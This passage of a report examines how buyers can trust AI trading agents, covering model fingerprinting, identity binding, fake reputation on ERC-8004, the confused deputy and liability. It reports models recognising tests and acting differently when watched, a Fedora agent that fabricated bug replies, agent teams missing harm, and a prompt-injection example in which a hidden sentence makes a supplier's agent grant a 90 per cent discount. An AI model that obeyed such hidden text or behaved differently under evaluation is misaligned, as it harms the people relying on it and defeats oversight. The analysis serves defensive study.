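To reset the record at the right moment, a buyer has to find out that something changed. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a method for identifying the language model inside an application by sending the application questions. The method distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95 per cent accuracy, using as few as eight exchanges.

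*Invisible Traces* (2025) explains that a useful question produces answers that differ greatly between models but vary little when the same model runs with different settings. The buyer's agent could put such questions to the supplier's agent before each large order and compare the answers with the previous ones. If the model has changed, the buyer can reset the record or ask the supplier to explain.

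The method does not detect changes to a model's instructions. Pasquini and colleagues designed it to recognise a model whatever its hidden instructions are, and even when the application retrieves outside documents or makes the model reason step by step. The method would therefore probably miss the new instruction to accept orders before checking the stock.

At 95 per cent accuracy, 100 checks on an agent that never changed could also produce about five false alarms, so a buyer should repeat a surprising result before acting on it. A supplier could try to detect the test questions and send them to the old model while the new one handles orders. Pasquini and colleagues argue that effective countermeasures against a resourceful questioner may be difficult or even impossible, but the buyer still has to assume that the model answering its questions will also process its order.

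### Binding an identity to code

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the program part of the agent's identity, rather than having buyers look for changes. The identifier combines a cryptographic fingerprint of the code, a fingerprint of a settings file that includes the agent's behavioural rules, an identifier for the user and a readable name. The user registers the identifier on a blockchain.

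The agent then runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which can prove that a particular program produced a particular output without revealing the program's private inputs. If someone alters the code, its fingerprint no longer matches the registered one and the agent cannot produce a valid proof. This is stronger than a signature, because anyone who steals a private key can sign messages from any program. Each proof also verifies the one before it, so nobody can skip a step, such as authorising a payment, without being detected.

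In a test on an ordinary Apple M1 computer, each proof took 15 to 40 seconds to generate and less than a tenth of a second to check. Generating the five proofs for a three-turn exchange took about 2 minutes 43 seconds. That delay is acceptable for a $20,000 order, but not for an agent that has to reply within seconds.

The supplier can still update its agent, but it has to register the change. The system records the time and version, so the buyer knows when to restart the count.

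The main unknown is the language model, which usually runs on another company's server. Lin and colleagues can prove that an answer came from OpenAI's server, for example, and that nobody altered it on the way, but not which model produced it. LLMmap could help identify the model, and the registered settings file could expose some of the changed instructions that LLMmap is likely to miss. Even together, they would not detect a change inside an outside tool, such as a stock database that starts returning old figures.

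Unchanged code can also be bad. The buyer sees only a fingerprint of the program, which might have contained a rule from the start to treat orders above $10,000 differently. The first large order would then go wrong even though every proof was valid.

### Tested conduct and later conduct

An agent may also behave differently when someone is watching. Developers cannot yet guarantee that AI systems will always behave as intended, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. Reid and colleagues point out that a test can show that an agent has a capability but not that it lacks one. A single example would prove that a supplier's agent can deceive a customer, but to prove that it can't, testers would have to try every situation, possibly against an operator who wants to hide the ability.

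Some models recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic examined the internal states of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and found that in 43 per cent of the transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5, was 32 per cent. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little or nothing about how the model's behaviour changed as a result. Without that information, a buyer cannot tell whether the model will behave better or worse outside a test, or by how much.

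*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that differences between testing and later use create uncertainty, but do not prove that a system has a dangerous hidden capability. Records of real orders are less exposed to this problem than test results, because the supplier's agent was doing its normal work. But they cover only what customers could see. If each customer sent confidential drawings with its order and the agent passed them to a competitor, five hundred accurate reports of punctual delivery would not reveal it.

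More deliveries would not help, and neither would proof that the model and code have stayed the same, since an unchanged agent can behave differently when nobody is checking. But the buyer has full access to its own systems. Reid and colleagues recommend testing how well a deployment withstands a capable and hostile counterparty. Before sending any drawings, the buyer could have its staff play a dishonest supplier and see how much its purchasing agent gives away.

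## How agents can manufacture a track record

Someone who wants the buyer's $20,000 can build a good record just to get it. Some methods fill the record with deals that never took place, while others use honest work to mislead. Dishonest traders knew most of these methods long before software agents existed, but one person can now run thousands of accounts at once.

### Six methods

In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities and passes them off as separate parties. The supplier's operator might open 50 accounts and have each one place an order with the supplier's agent and file a good report. No parts leave the warehouse, and the money only moves between the operator's own accounts, so the attack costs little more than the transaction fees. Reid and colleagues add that an attacker can take over other agents and make them act on its behalf.

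Mutual praise involves separate parties. Ten suppliers with different owners might agree to rate one another highly. If a marketplace checked that every account belonged to a different person, it would catch the 50 invented customers but not the ten suppliers.

A competitor can also file complaints about orders that never took place. Under the beta formula, pushing a good supplier below the buyer's threshold of about 0.91 takes fewer false reports than lifting an unknown agent above it. Two complaints would lower the score of the supplier's agent from 0.94 to just under the threshold, while an unknown agent would need ten invented successes to pass it.

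An operator can mislead buyers even if every entry in the record is true, for example by having the agent accept only easy tasks. If an agent receives 1,000 requests, completes the 50 simplest and declines the rest, its record contains 50 successes and usually no trace of the 950 requests it declined.

People already pad their records in open-source software, where anyone can propose a change to the code by opening a "pull request". GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* describes people who copied other contributors' pull requests. OpenClaw displayed badges for the number of accepted requests, and its maintainers treated a high number as a sign of trust. Pursell (2024), in *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs*, warned about accounts that approved or commented on long-closed pull requests, which made them look like contributors to projects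 they had never worked on.

An operator can also sell an identity together with its record. The new owner then appears to have filled hundreds of orders that somebody else filled. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for registering agents on blockchains, makes this easy because each agent's registration is a transferable token. The sale may be legitimate, as when one company takes over another. But a thief might outbid an honest buyer, because the thief could recover the purchase price with one stolen payment, while the honest buyer would gain only slightly better prices on future sales.

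Finally, an operator can earn trust on small deals and then cheat on a large one.

### The price of fifty small deals

Suppose an operator buys parts for $210 and has its agent sell them for $200, losing $10 on each of 50 deals, or $500 in total. Every customer receives the right parts on time, and the agent's score rises to 0.98. The operator then accepts $20,000 from a buyer, ships nothing and keeps $19,500 after its earlier losses. It could prepare 40 identities this way and break even if only one attracted a $20,000 order.

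If the operator makes an ordinary profit on the small deals, it earns money while it builds the record.

Giving more weight to expensive orders raises the cost of the fraud. If orders count in proportion to their value, with every $20,000 of sales counting as one full outcome, the operator needs more than $180,000 of honest sales to pass the buyer's threshold. If it loses $10 on each $200 sale, this takes about 900 deals and costs about $9,000. That cost is still less than half of what the operator can steal with a single order, and it might accept several large orders before the first delivery is due.

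The operator would save most of this money if it could act as its own customer. A marketplace therefore needs to know whether 900 deals came from 900 customers or from one.

### Why identities are hard to count

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur argued that strangers on a large network cannot establish by themselves whether two identities belong to the same party. Participants in the model know one another only through messages, and their signatures do not reveal this.

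The only direct test of whether identities belong to different parties is to make them do something that one party could not do alone. For example, the marketplace could give every account a different puzzle to solve in the same minute. The puzzles must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with 1,000 times that participant's computing power can pass as 1,000 participants.

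The marketplace must also test every account at the same time. If it tests them one after another, the attacker can use one computer to solve the puzzle for each account in turn, and can create an unlimited number of accounts.

Recommendations from existing members do not solve the problem. Suppose the marketplace accepts anyone whom five members vouch for. An attacker who has obtained five memberships can use them to vouch for any number of invented newcomers. If honest members run their tests at different times, even an attacker with very little computing power can present a different identity to each group of five. With 1,000 honest members, the attacker can obtain 200 identities this way.

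Douceur concludes that only a central authority can keep identities distinct, unless three conditions hold: all participants have nearly equal resources, they test all identities simultaneously across the whole system, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of faulty participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system. Equal resources are even less plausible now that people can rent thousands of computers by the hour.

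The authority may be easy to overlook. For example, a system that identifies participants by internet address depends on the organisations that allocate addresses, and may lose its protection if they change how they allocate them.

A fee for each identity differs from a puzzle because an attacker can reuse a computer to solve more puzzles but cannot recover the fee. An attacker will still pay whenever the identities are worth more than the fees.

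### Scores that treat every identity alike

A marketplace that cannot tell how many parties it is dealing with can still look for a way to calculate scores that makes invented identities useless. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) addresses this problem.

Their negative result concerns symmetric scores, which depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on the agents' identities. A plain average is symmetric, because swapping two agents' names and all their ratings would swap their scores. Traupman describes the result as a proof that any symmetric reputation system is theoretically vulnerable to Sybil attack.

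For example, suppose a marketplace has 1,000 agents and the best of them has 300 excellent ratings. An attacker creates 1,000 new identities and copies every rating, so that each real agent has a double with the same ratings from the other doubles. A symmetric rule must give the best agent and its double the same score, because their patterns of ratings are identical.

To tell the real market from the copy, the marketplace or the buyer has to choose a starting point. If the buyer counts only trust it can trace from itself through parties it already deals with, the copied market has no effect, because no real trader has a link to the copy. The attacker then has to persuade or pay somebody in the real market to create one. EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers are one such starting point.

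Choosing a starting point is necessary, but it isn't enough. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes Cheng and Friedman's positive result as covering only certain asymmetric mechanisms, and proposes stronger requirements to prevent the most profitable attacks. A marketplace that adopts an asymmetric score still has to check whether its particular formula resists such attacks.

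### The ERC-8004 registries

The largest test of an open reputation system for AI agents so far began on 29 January 2026, when ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined its use on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from launch until 13 May. By then people had registered 173,473 agents and submitted 155,300 pieces of feedback.

The design has three parts. The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token that can point to a file describing its services. The Reputation Registry stores feedback as a number and up to two labels, such as "uptime". The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no working version of it on the three blockchains.

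The only rule on who may rate an agent bars its owner and authorised operators. An owner can get around this by leaving feedback from a new wallet, the blockchain equivalent of an account.

In an early, stricter draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent that accepted a task also authorised the client to leave feedback on it. This would have kept out complaints from competitors who had never placed an order, although an owner could still have authorised invented customers. The version that went live lets almost anyone comment, so an agent can't block feedback from a dissatisfied client or a malicious stranger.

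Most of the registered agents were placeholders. Only 3 per cent on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

### Four conditions for a usable score

The study sets four conditions that an agent's average rating must meet before a buyer can rely on it, and the registry's plain average meets none of them. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few hostile reviewers must not be able to move the average to any value they like. Each piece of feedback must reflect a real interaction, and manipulating the average must cost more than the manipulator can gain.

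Reviewers can choose their own labels and units, so the numbers do not share a scale. On Base, about 730 entries record revenue, often in the thousands, while others are ratings out of 100. On Ethereum, reviewers using the label "review" gave some marks out of 5 and others out of 100, so a 4 could be very good or very bad.

The average is also easy to move, because the contract accepts ratings as large as 10³⁸, positive or negative. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 entries averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

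An obvious remedy is to reject anything outside a range of 0 to 100. An attacker must then submit several top ratings instead of one enormous number. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and the attacker adds *k* ratings of 100. The new average is (*nm* + 100*k*)/(*n* + *k*). For this to reach a target *τ*, the attacker needs

*k* = ⌈*n*(*τ* − *m*)/(100 − *τ*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If the supplier's agent has 50 ratings averaging 80, raising the average to 90 takes 50 × 10/10 = 50 top ratings. Raising it to 95 takes 50 × 15/5 = 150.

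At the median fee, the 50 ratings would cost $2.75 on Ethereum and about 14 cents on Base. Most agents would be cheaper to promote because they have far fewer ratings. Among entries on a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent on each blockchain needed one more top rating to reach 90, and between 68 and 88 per cent of agents needed five or fewer.

Almost none of the feedback came with evidence of a real interaction. Reviewers can attach a proof of payment or a reference to a task, but at least 98.7 per cent of entries on each blockchain had neither. For 93.8 per cent of reviewers on Base, the study also found no payments of the kind used by x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for web services in digital dollars. Some of these reviewers may have paid in another way, so this does not prove that their reviews were false.

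The few proofs of payment helped little because the registry does not verify them. On Base, 92.6 per cent of the entries with a declared proof came from reviewers the study flagged as likely Sybils, the same share as among entries without evidence.

Manipulation was also very cheap. The median cost of moving an agent's average past 90 was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. Among agents on Base with traceable payments, the median agent had received 70 cents in total, 259 times the median cost of manipulation there. A $20,000 order would be worth more than seven million times that cost.

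At the median fee, someone could reproduce all 122,798 pieces of feedback on Base for about $330, plus the cost of registering the invented agents.

However, ERC-8004's designers never recommended a plain average. CryptoSlate reports that the specification warns of Sybil attacks and spam when nobody filters the reviewers, and that anyone requesting a summary must list the reviewers to include. This is sound advice and fits Cheng and Friedman's result, because the list serves as a starting point. But a buyer new to the market has no such list, and the services meant to rate reviewers under the specification had not yet appeared when the study was done.

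### Who wrote the reviews

The study looked for past manipulation by tracing each reviewer's wallet to the account that first funded it. It flagged groups of reviewers whose money came from the same source, then recalculated every agent's score without their feedback.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of feedback | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
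| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Feedback with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The flagged shares probably include some honest reviewers, because a shared source of money doesn't prove fraud. For example, a company might fund wallets for many genuine employees.

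In some cases, the reviewers' behaviour makes an innocent explanation less likely. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets were never active again. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common source of money wrote 21,863 pieces of feedback about only 312 agents.

Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged feedback raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The study does not establish whether anyone intended to harm the agents that lost points.

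On Ethereum, the flagged reviewers concentrated on agents that a buyer might choose. Among rated agents, they had reviewed 81 per cent of those with a valid file and a listed service, but only 9 per cent of those with no file. A buyer who ignored the placeholders would therefore have seen a higher proportion of manipulated scores.

### Moltbook's agents and their owners

The number of accounts can be misleading even without reviews. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers found more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but could identify only about 17,000 human principals. That is an average of 88 agents per identified principal.

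A buyer who counted 88 recommendations from Moltbook agents as 88 independent opinions might be hearing from one person. Running many agents is not necessarily dishonest, though, and the researchers may have missed some of the people behind these agents.

### Kai Gritun and the xz-utils backdoor

An agent can also build a record quickly by doing real work. On 1 February 2026, an agent called Kai Gritun opened an account on GitHub, the main website for sharing open-source code. Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports that the agent opened 103 pull requests in 95 projects within two weeks. Several projects, including the widely used development tool Nx, accepted its changes, and their maintainers did not know it was an AI.

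The agent then emailed maintainers to offer paid consulting, citing the accepted changes as credentials. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) quotes one email in which the agent introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent and wrote, "I have 6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw". Apostol describes its fixes as technically correct and reports no malicious code. As far as anyone knows, Kai Gritun was advertising its services with a record it had earned.

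The case worried security researchers because an attacker had recently used the same kind of record to get malicious code into widely used software. In 2024, developers discovered that xz-utils, a set of compression tools found on many Linux computers, contained a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to get in. The person responsible had made useful contributions for about two and a half years and had become one of the project's maintainers. Developers caught the backdoor before it reached the stable releases of the major Linux distributions, and nobody is known to have exploited it. The attacker used the small-deals method with code instead of machine parts. Years of honest work led to a position from which one dishonest change could reach a huge number of computers.

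Few attackers would put in the time and skill that this took, which gave other projects some protection. Grith, a software vendor, argues that agents have removed that protection, and gives the example of an agent that worked unsupervised on Fedora, a Linux operating system. *Rogue AI Agent Wrecked Fedora's Installer* (Kunal, 2026) reports that the agent reassigned bug reports, made up replies to them and got a change accepted into the installer that Fedora and several other systems use.

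Grith goes too far in saying that the agent did in days what took the xz-utils attacker years. Kunal says the agent had been active for weeks, but the comparison is overstated on either timescale. Kai Gritun and the Fedora agent both persuaded maintainers to accept individual changes, but neither became a maintainer, the position the xz-utils attacker needed. Agents have made the early part of such an attack much easier, but it isn't yet clear whether they can as easily win the personal trust that the later part requires.

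### Rating sellers through the buyer's own payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers the best answer so far to the problem of invented customers. It uses payments instead of reviews and starts from the buyer. The research comes from Circle, which issues the digital dollar used for most x402 payments and so has an interest in showing that payment records are enough.

Anduin looks at the suppliers that the buyer already pays, then at their other customers, and then at where else those customers spend money. Suppose that in the past 90 days the buyer has paid a steel merchant $8,000. Another manufacturer has paid the same merchant $5,000 and has also paid a bearing seller $3,000. The connection between the buyer and the bearing seller is only as strong as its smallest payment:

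min($8,000, $5,000, $3,000) = $3,000

A fraudster can invent 1,000 customers and have them pay its own bearing shop any amount, because the money comes straight back. But the shop has no connection to the buyer until one of the invented customers pays the steel merchant. To get a rating of $3,000, the fraudster must pay at least $3,000 to suppliers the buyer already uses, however many identities it creates.

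The basic version of the rating adds up these connections but never counts more than the buyer has spent. Many sellers then reach the same maximum, and the buyer cannot rank them. An "amplified" version counts the buyer's payment to the steel merchant once for each customer who links the merchant to the new seller. A seller with many such customers can then score higher, so there are fewer ties.

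Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings on 66 million x402 payments made on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The payments totalled only $6.1 million, and the median was one cent. The researchers calculated ratings from the 90 days before 21 June, then checked which new seller each buyer paid in the following 30 days. Of 136,646 buyers, only 813 tried a new seller that at least two buyers had used before.

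These 813 buyers had an average of 381 sellers to choose from. Anduin's amplified rating gave first place to the seller the buyer chose in 22.8 per cent of cases. Ranking sellers by their total number of customers did so in only 3.7 per cent. A standard recommendation method, which counts only the customers who share a supplier with the buyer, did slightly better than Anduin, at 23.2 per cent.

Anduin's advantage is that it costs more to manipulate. In a simulation, Ramji and colleagues added a fraudulent seller and as many invented customers as it needed, then calculated the least it could spend to rank first for all 813 buyers. This cost $358 when sellers were ranked by the count of shared customers and $8,259 when they were ranked by Anduin's amplified rating, which is 23 times as much and equal to 20 per cent of everything those buyers had spent.

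A fraudster doesn't have to deceive every buyer, though. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and reaching first place in only that buyer's ranking cost $291. A market with $20,000 orders would probably be more expensive to attack, because honest sellers' ratings would be based on larger payments. But if the best honest bearing seller has a rating of $3,000, the fraudster can overtake it for slightly more than that and then collect $20,000.

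The fraudster might even recover some of the $3,000. Ramji and colleagues treat money paid to honest suppliers as lost, which is reasonable when it buys a web service the fraudster has no use for. But a fraudster that bought steel could resell it.

### What Anduin must take for granted

A payment shows that somebody bought from a seller, but not that the goods arrived, so a cheated customer's payment still counts in the seller's favour. The test has the same limitation, because it measures how well Anduin predicts which seller a buyer will choose, not whether the choice turned out well.

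The proof that manipulation is expensive also assumes that no honest customer has ever paid the fraudulent seller, so it doesn't cover an operator that fills 50 small orders properly before stealing a large payment. The 50 customers are real, and if they also buy from the steel merchant, their payments raise the operator's rating at no cost beyond the $10 it loses on each deal.

The most important assumption is that the fraudster controls none of the suppliers that the buyer already pays. Suppose the fraudster becomes one of those suppliers by selling the buyer $200 worth of bearings and delivering them on time. It then invents 100 customers, each of which pays $200 to the account that sold the bearings and $200 to a second shop the fraudster owns. Under the amplified formula, the buyer's $200 counts 100 times, and the second shop receives a rating of $20,000.

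The fraudster loses only the fees on 200 payments, which total $3.40 at the average fee Ramji and colleagues use. The basic version would limit the second shop's rating to $200, but it ranked the right seller first for only about 5 per cent of buyers. A buyer who wants the more accurate rating must therefore choose which of its past suppliers to trust as starting points, and one on-time delivery is weak evidence that a supplier deserves that trust.

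## What a valid delegation chain leaves unsettled

A buyer who finds track records too easy to fake may insist on a delegation chain. A chain is harder to fake because it has to start with a key the buyer already accepts. But the buyer can lose its $20,000 even if every signature in the chain is genuine.

### Permission and performance

A chain shows that the supplier permitted its agent to accept the order, but not how often the agent gets orders right. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites tests of 14 leading agents that became more accurate over 18 months but not more reliable. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it consistently.

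This is a good reason not to treat a chain as a forecast, but a chain has a different use, which is to give the buyer a claim when the forecast fails. Suppose the agent delivers the right parts on 90 per cent of orders and the supplier refunds the price of the rest. On average, the order is worth 0.9 × $2,000, or $1,800, to the buyer. If a failure would also stop a production line at a cost of $30,000, and the contract excludes that loss, the order is worth

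0.9 × $2,000 − 0.1 × $30,000 = −$1,200

The supplier answers for the price in both cases. The second buyer needs either a more reliable agent or a contract that covers more than the price.

### The confused deputy

An agent can also do harm with valid authority because someone has misled it. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after an incident Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988.

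Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, let its customers run a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept statistics about its own use. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One customer gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the billing records.

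Nobody had forged or stolen a permission. Hardy says the problem is that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from Tymshare and from the customer, and no way to indicate which it was using. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, tokens that identify a file and give permission to write to it. A customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a customer without one for the billing file could not make the compiler overwrite it.

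The supplier's agent is in a similar position. It has the supplier's authority to set prices, and it reads documents that customers send. Suppose a dishonest customer sends a technical drawing with a hidden sentence saying that its account qualifies for a 90 per cent discount. If the agent acts on that sentence, it will sell $20,000 worth of parts for $2,000 and sign the acceptance with a valid key.

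Security researchers call this trick prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and does not inherently distinguish between them.

Capabilities help less here than they did with the compiler. Fixed code determined which permission the compiler used for each file, but a language model chooses by reading text, some of which may come from an attacker. According to the news site The Record, the NCSC expects that no product will fully remove the risk of prompt injection.

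Signatures do stop some deceptions. Cheong and colleagues describe experiments by Shapira and others in which an impostor gained an administrator's access to an agent just by using a false display name. An agent that required a signature would have rejected the impostor. But a signature on the dishonest customer's drawing would prove only that the customer sent it.

### Narrow grants and the work that falls between them

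According to SecurityBrief UK, the NCSC advises restricting which systems an AI component can reach and which actions it can trigger. If the supplier capped discounts at 10 per cent in its grant and enforced the cap in software, the hidden sentence would cost it $2,000 instead of $18,000. The agent would still give away that $2,000 whenever the trick worked. Removing the agent's power to discount would prevent the loss, but the agent could no longer negotiate.

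Narrow grants have another drawback when several agents share a task. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents can behave less ethically than single agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

In one test, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

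With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The test set contained 28 patients with sepsis, so the teams' programs missed 16 or 17 more of them. The gap was only about one point with another model, Sonnet 4.6, and only three points with Mythos Preview on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation.

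The teams ran the finished program on real data less often than the single agent did, and they less often noticed harm or tried to fix the harm they noticed. These three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker on the news task. Agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned part of the work, even when they saw a problem they would have fixed if working alone.

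Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did having the agents review one another's work. Naming one agent as safety lead, with permission to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points compared with the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification increased the gain to 32 points. Without the specification, naming a lead helped some models more than others, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models.

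The safety lead was not accountable in Bovens's sense, since it answered to no forum and had nothing to lose. The result is therefore evidence about how to divide work, not about deterrence. It suggests narrow grants involve a trade-off. If the supplier splits an order among eight agents, each with a narrow permission, a misled agent can do little damage, but perhaps none of them will stop a bad order. An agent with the authority to check and correct everything could stop it, but would be a more valuable target for an attacker. The buyer can't tell from the chain which arrangement the supplier has chosen.

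In all these cases the supplier is still responsible for what its agents do. If a third party's hidden text makes the supplier's agent send the buyer's parts to the wrong address, the buyer can claim against the supplier, and the supplier can pursue the third party.

### Several firms behind one agent

If the supplier's agent fails, the firms that trained its model, host that model or wrote the surrounding software may share the blame. They do not appear in the delegation chain, because they delegated no authority to the agent. Cheong and colleagues argue that US agency law fits this arrangement badly, because it assumes that one principal controls one agent. Several firms share control of an AI agent, and the user cannot see or change most of what they do.

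The buyer can largely ignore this, because it has a contract with the supplier. People outside that contract are worse off. Suppose the agent ships bearings of the wrong grade, and a machine breaks and injures a worker at the buyer's factory. The worker has no contract with the supplier or any firm behind its agent, and has to show that one of them is liable.

Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit within the scope of their work, and some scholars would extend this liability to AI providers. Cheong and colleagues object that courts decide what falls within that scope by asking, for example, whether the employee was drunk or pursuing a personal aim. An AI agent doesn't get drunk or pursue personal aims, so these tests can't separate the acts a provider should answer for from those it should not.

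Product liability is another route. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains that US courts usually hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful, but hold a service provider liable only if it was careless. Software has features of both products and services, so the worker may not know in advance whether they must prove a defect or carelessness.

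The difficulty grows when agents pass work to other agents. In a June 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website, Anita Srinivasan considers an agent from one company that delegates to a second company's agent, which in turn uses a third's. The law on component parts assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts beforehand. Here the first agent assembled the combination while working, and no person chose it. A court would have to decide whether the first agent's developer counts as the assembler of a combination it never specified.

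California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. It bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that somebody else was at fault. Each of the three companies could therefore still blame the other two, though not its own agent's autonomy. As Anita Srinivasan notes, the law does not settle which of them has to pay.

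The choice of rule could greatly affect how much the worker recovers. Suppose the injury costs $300,000, the three companies are 50, 30 and 20 per cent at fault, and the first is bankrupt. If each company pays only its own share, the worker receives $150,000. Under joint and several liability, the worker can collect the full $300,000 from either of the others. Gabison and Xian expect courts to apply this second rule when they cannot separate the causes.

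Anita Srinivasan wants legislators to decide in advance who is responsible for an accident, perhaps by presuming that it is primarily the coordinating agent's developer. She would also require a record of every handoff between agents. Signed delegation chains could supply part of that record by showing who passed on the work, but they would not show whose mistake caused the accident.

### Fronts, empty companies and distant courts

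A chain can also lead to the wrong person. Somebody who wants to stay hidden can pay, pressure or trick another person into passing an identity check, then run agents under that person's name. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this as one of the weaknesses of China's national identity system for agents, which the paper's authors helped to build. They expect a black market in verified accounts, because earlier real-name registration schemes all produced one. The system checks each person only once, so any number of agents can run under one recruit's name. A trace would then work as designed but lead to someone who can't explain the agents' orders or pay for the resulting harm.

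A similar problem arises when the chain leads to a company with few assets. Suppose it leads to a registered firm that has only $3,000 in the bank. Even if the buyer wins its case and collects all $3,000 at no cost, it still loses $17,000 on a failed order. The order is worth placing only if the probability of success is above 17,000/19,000, or about 0.89. The threshold was 0.91 with no chain at all, so a chain of valid grants has barely changed the decision.

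Distance can have the same effect. The buyer's agent can verify a foreign supplier's signatures as easily as a local one's, but suing abroad may cost more than the $20,000 at stake. Countries have no agreements yet to recognise one another's agent identities, according to He and colleagues. They argue that countries whose courts restrain the state must refuse tracing requests from countries whose courts do not, unless the requests meet the same legal standards. They predict that trade between agents will split between these two groups of countries.

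### A stolen key

A thief who copies the supplier's private key can sign a $20,000 acceptance that passes every check and direct the payment to the thief's account. The chain names a company that knew nothing about the order.

The buyer may have no claim against that company, which did nothing to suggest that it had accepted. That could change if the company discovers the theft and fails to warn its customers.

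A marketplace could settle the question in advance by making each member responsible for anything signed with its key until it reports the key stolen. The buyer could then hold the supplier accountable, even if the supplier was innocent, and suppliers would have a strong reason to protect their keys. No such terms bind suppliers on the open internet.

Sharing a key causes a milder problem. In the Chinese system, an agent's sub-agents can use its key, so a signature does not show which of them acted. This matters little to the buyer, since the agent and its sub-agents all have the same principal, but the principal will find it harder to discover what went wrong.

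### The missing issuer

A chain helps only buyers who accept the key at its root, and Reid and colleagues find no issuer for agents comparable to Let's Encrypt. Commercial platforms can vouch for agents that run on their own systems, but have no incentive to vouch for anyone else's. People who run agents on their own computers have no issuer to vouch for those agents. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to organise an issuer, but report that none has done so.

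The job probably also costs more than Let's Encrypt's. A program can check who controls a web address, but checking that an applicant is authorized to speak for a company often takes documents and staff.

Existing institutions fill part of the gap. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets customers of two banks authorise an agent to make purchases. The shop and the banks can tell that an agent made the payment, and the cardholder's bank already knows its customer. This works only for payments over the card network, so it does not cover a buyer who pays a stranger by bank transfer.

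The missing issuer does not make a supplier less accountable, but a buyer who cannot verify the supplier's identity may turn away an honest supplier.

### Privacy, exclusion and split-knowledge binding

An issuer that everyone accepted would solve that problem and create others. People it rejected could lose access to every service that required its credentials. If every agent had to reveal its principal, shops and platforms could also learn a great deal about the people who use agents.

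China's system is meant to keep principals accountable without revealing their identities to the businesses their agents deal with. Its designers call the method split-knowledge binding because two government bodies each hold half of the information linking a person to an agent.

A service run by the Ministry of Public Security first verifies a person's identity, partly through a face scan. It then sends the State Information Center a reference number for that person, but no name. The Center links the number to the public key of each agent the person registers and issues a credential stating that the agent has a verified principal. The ministry can match the number to a name but does not know about the agents. The Center has a record of the agents without the person's name, and a website that checks the credential receives neither.

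If an agent causes harm, a legal authority orders the Center to disclose the number and then orders the ministry to match it to a name. Only that authority sees both disclosures. Companies register in a similar way, but a government registry of organisations, rather than the ministry, checks their identity.

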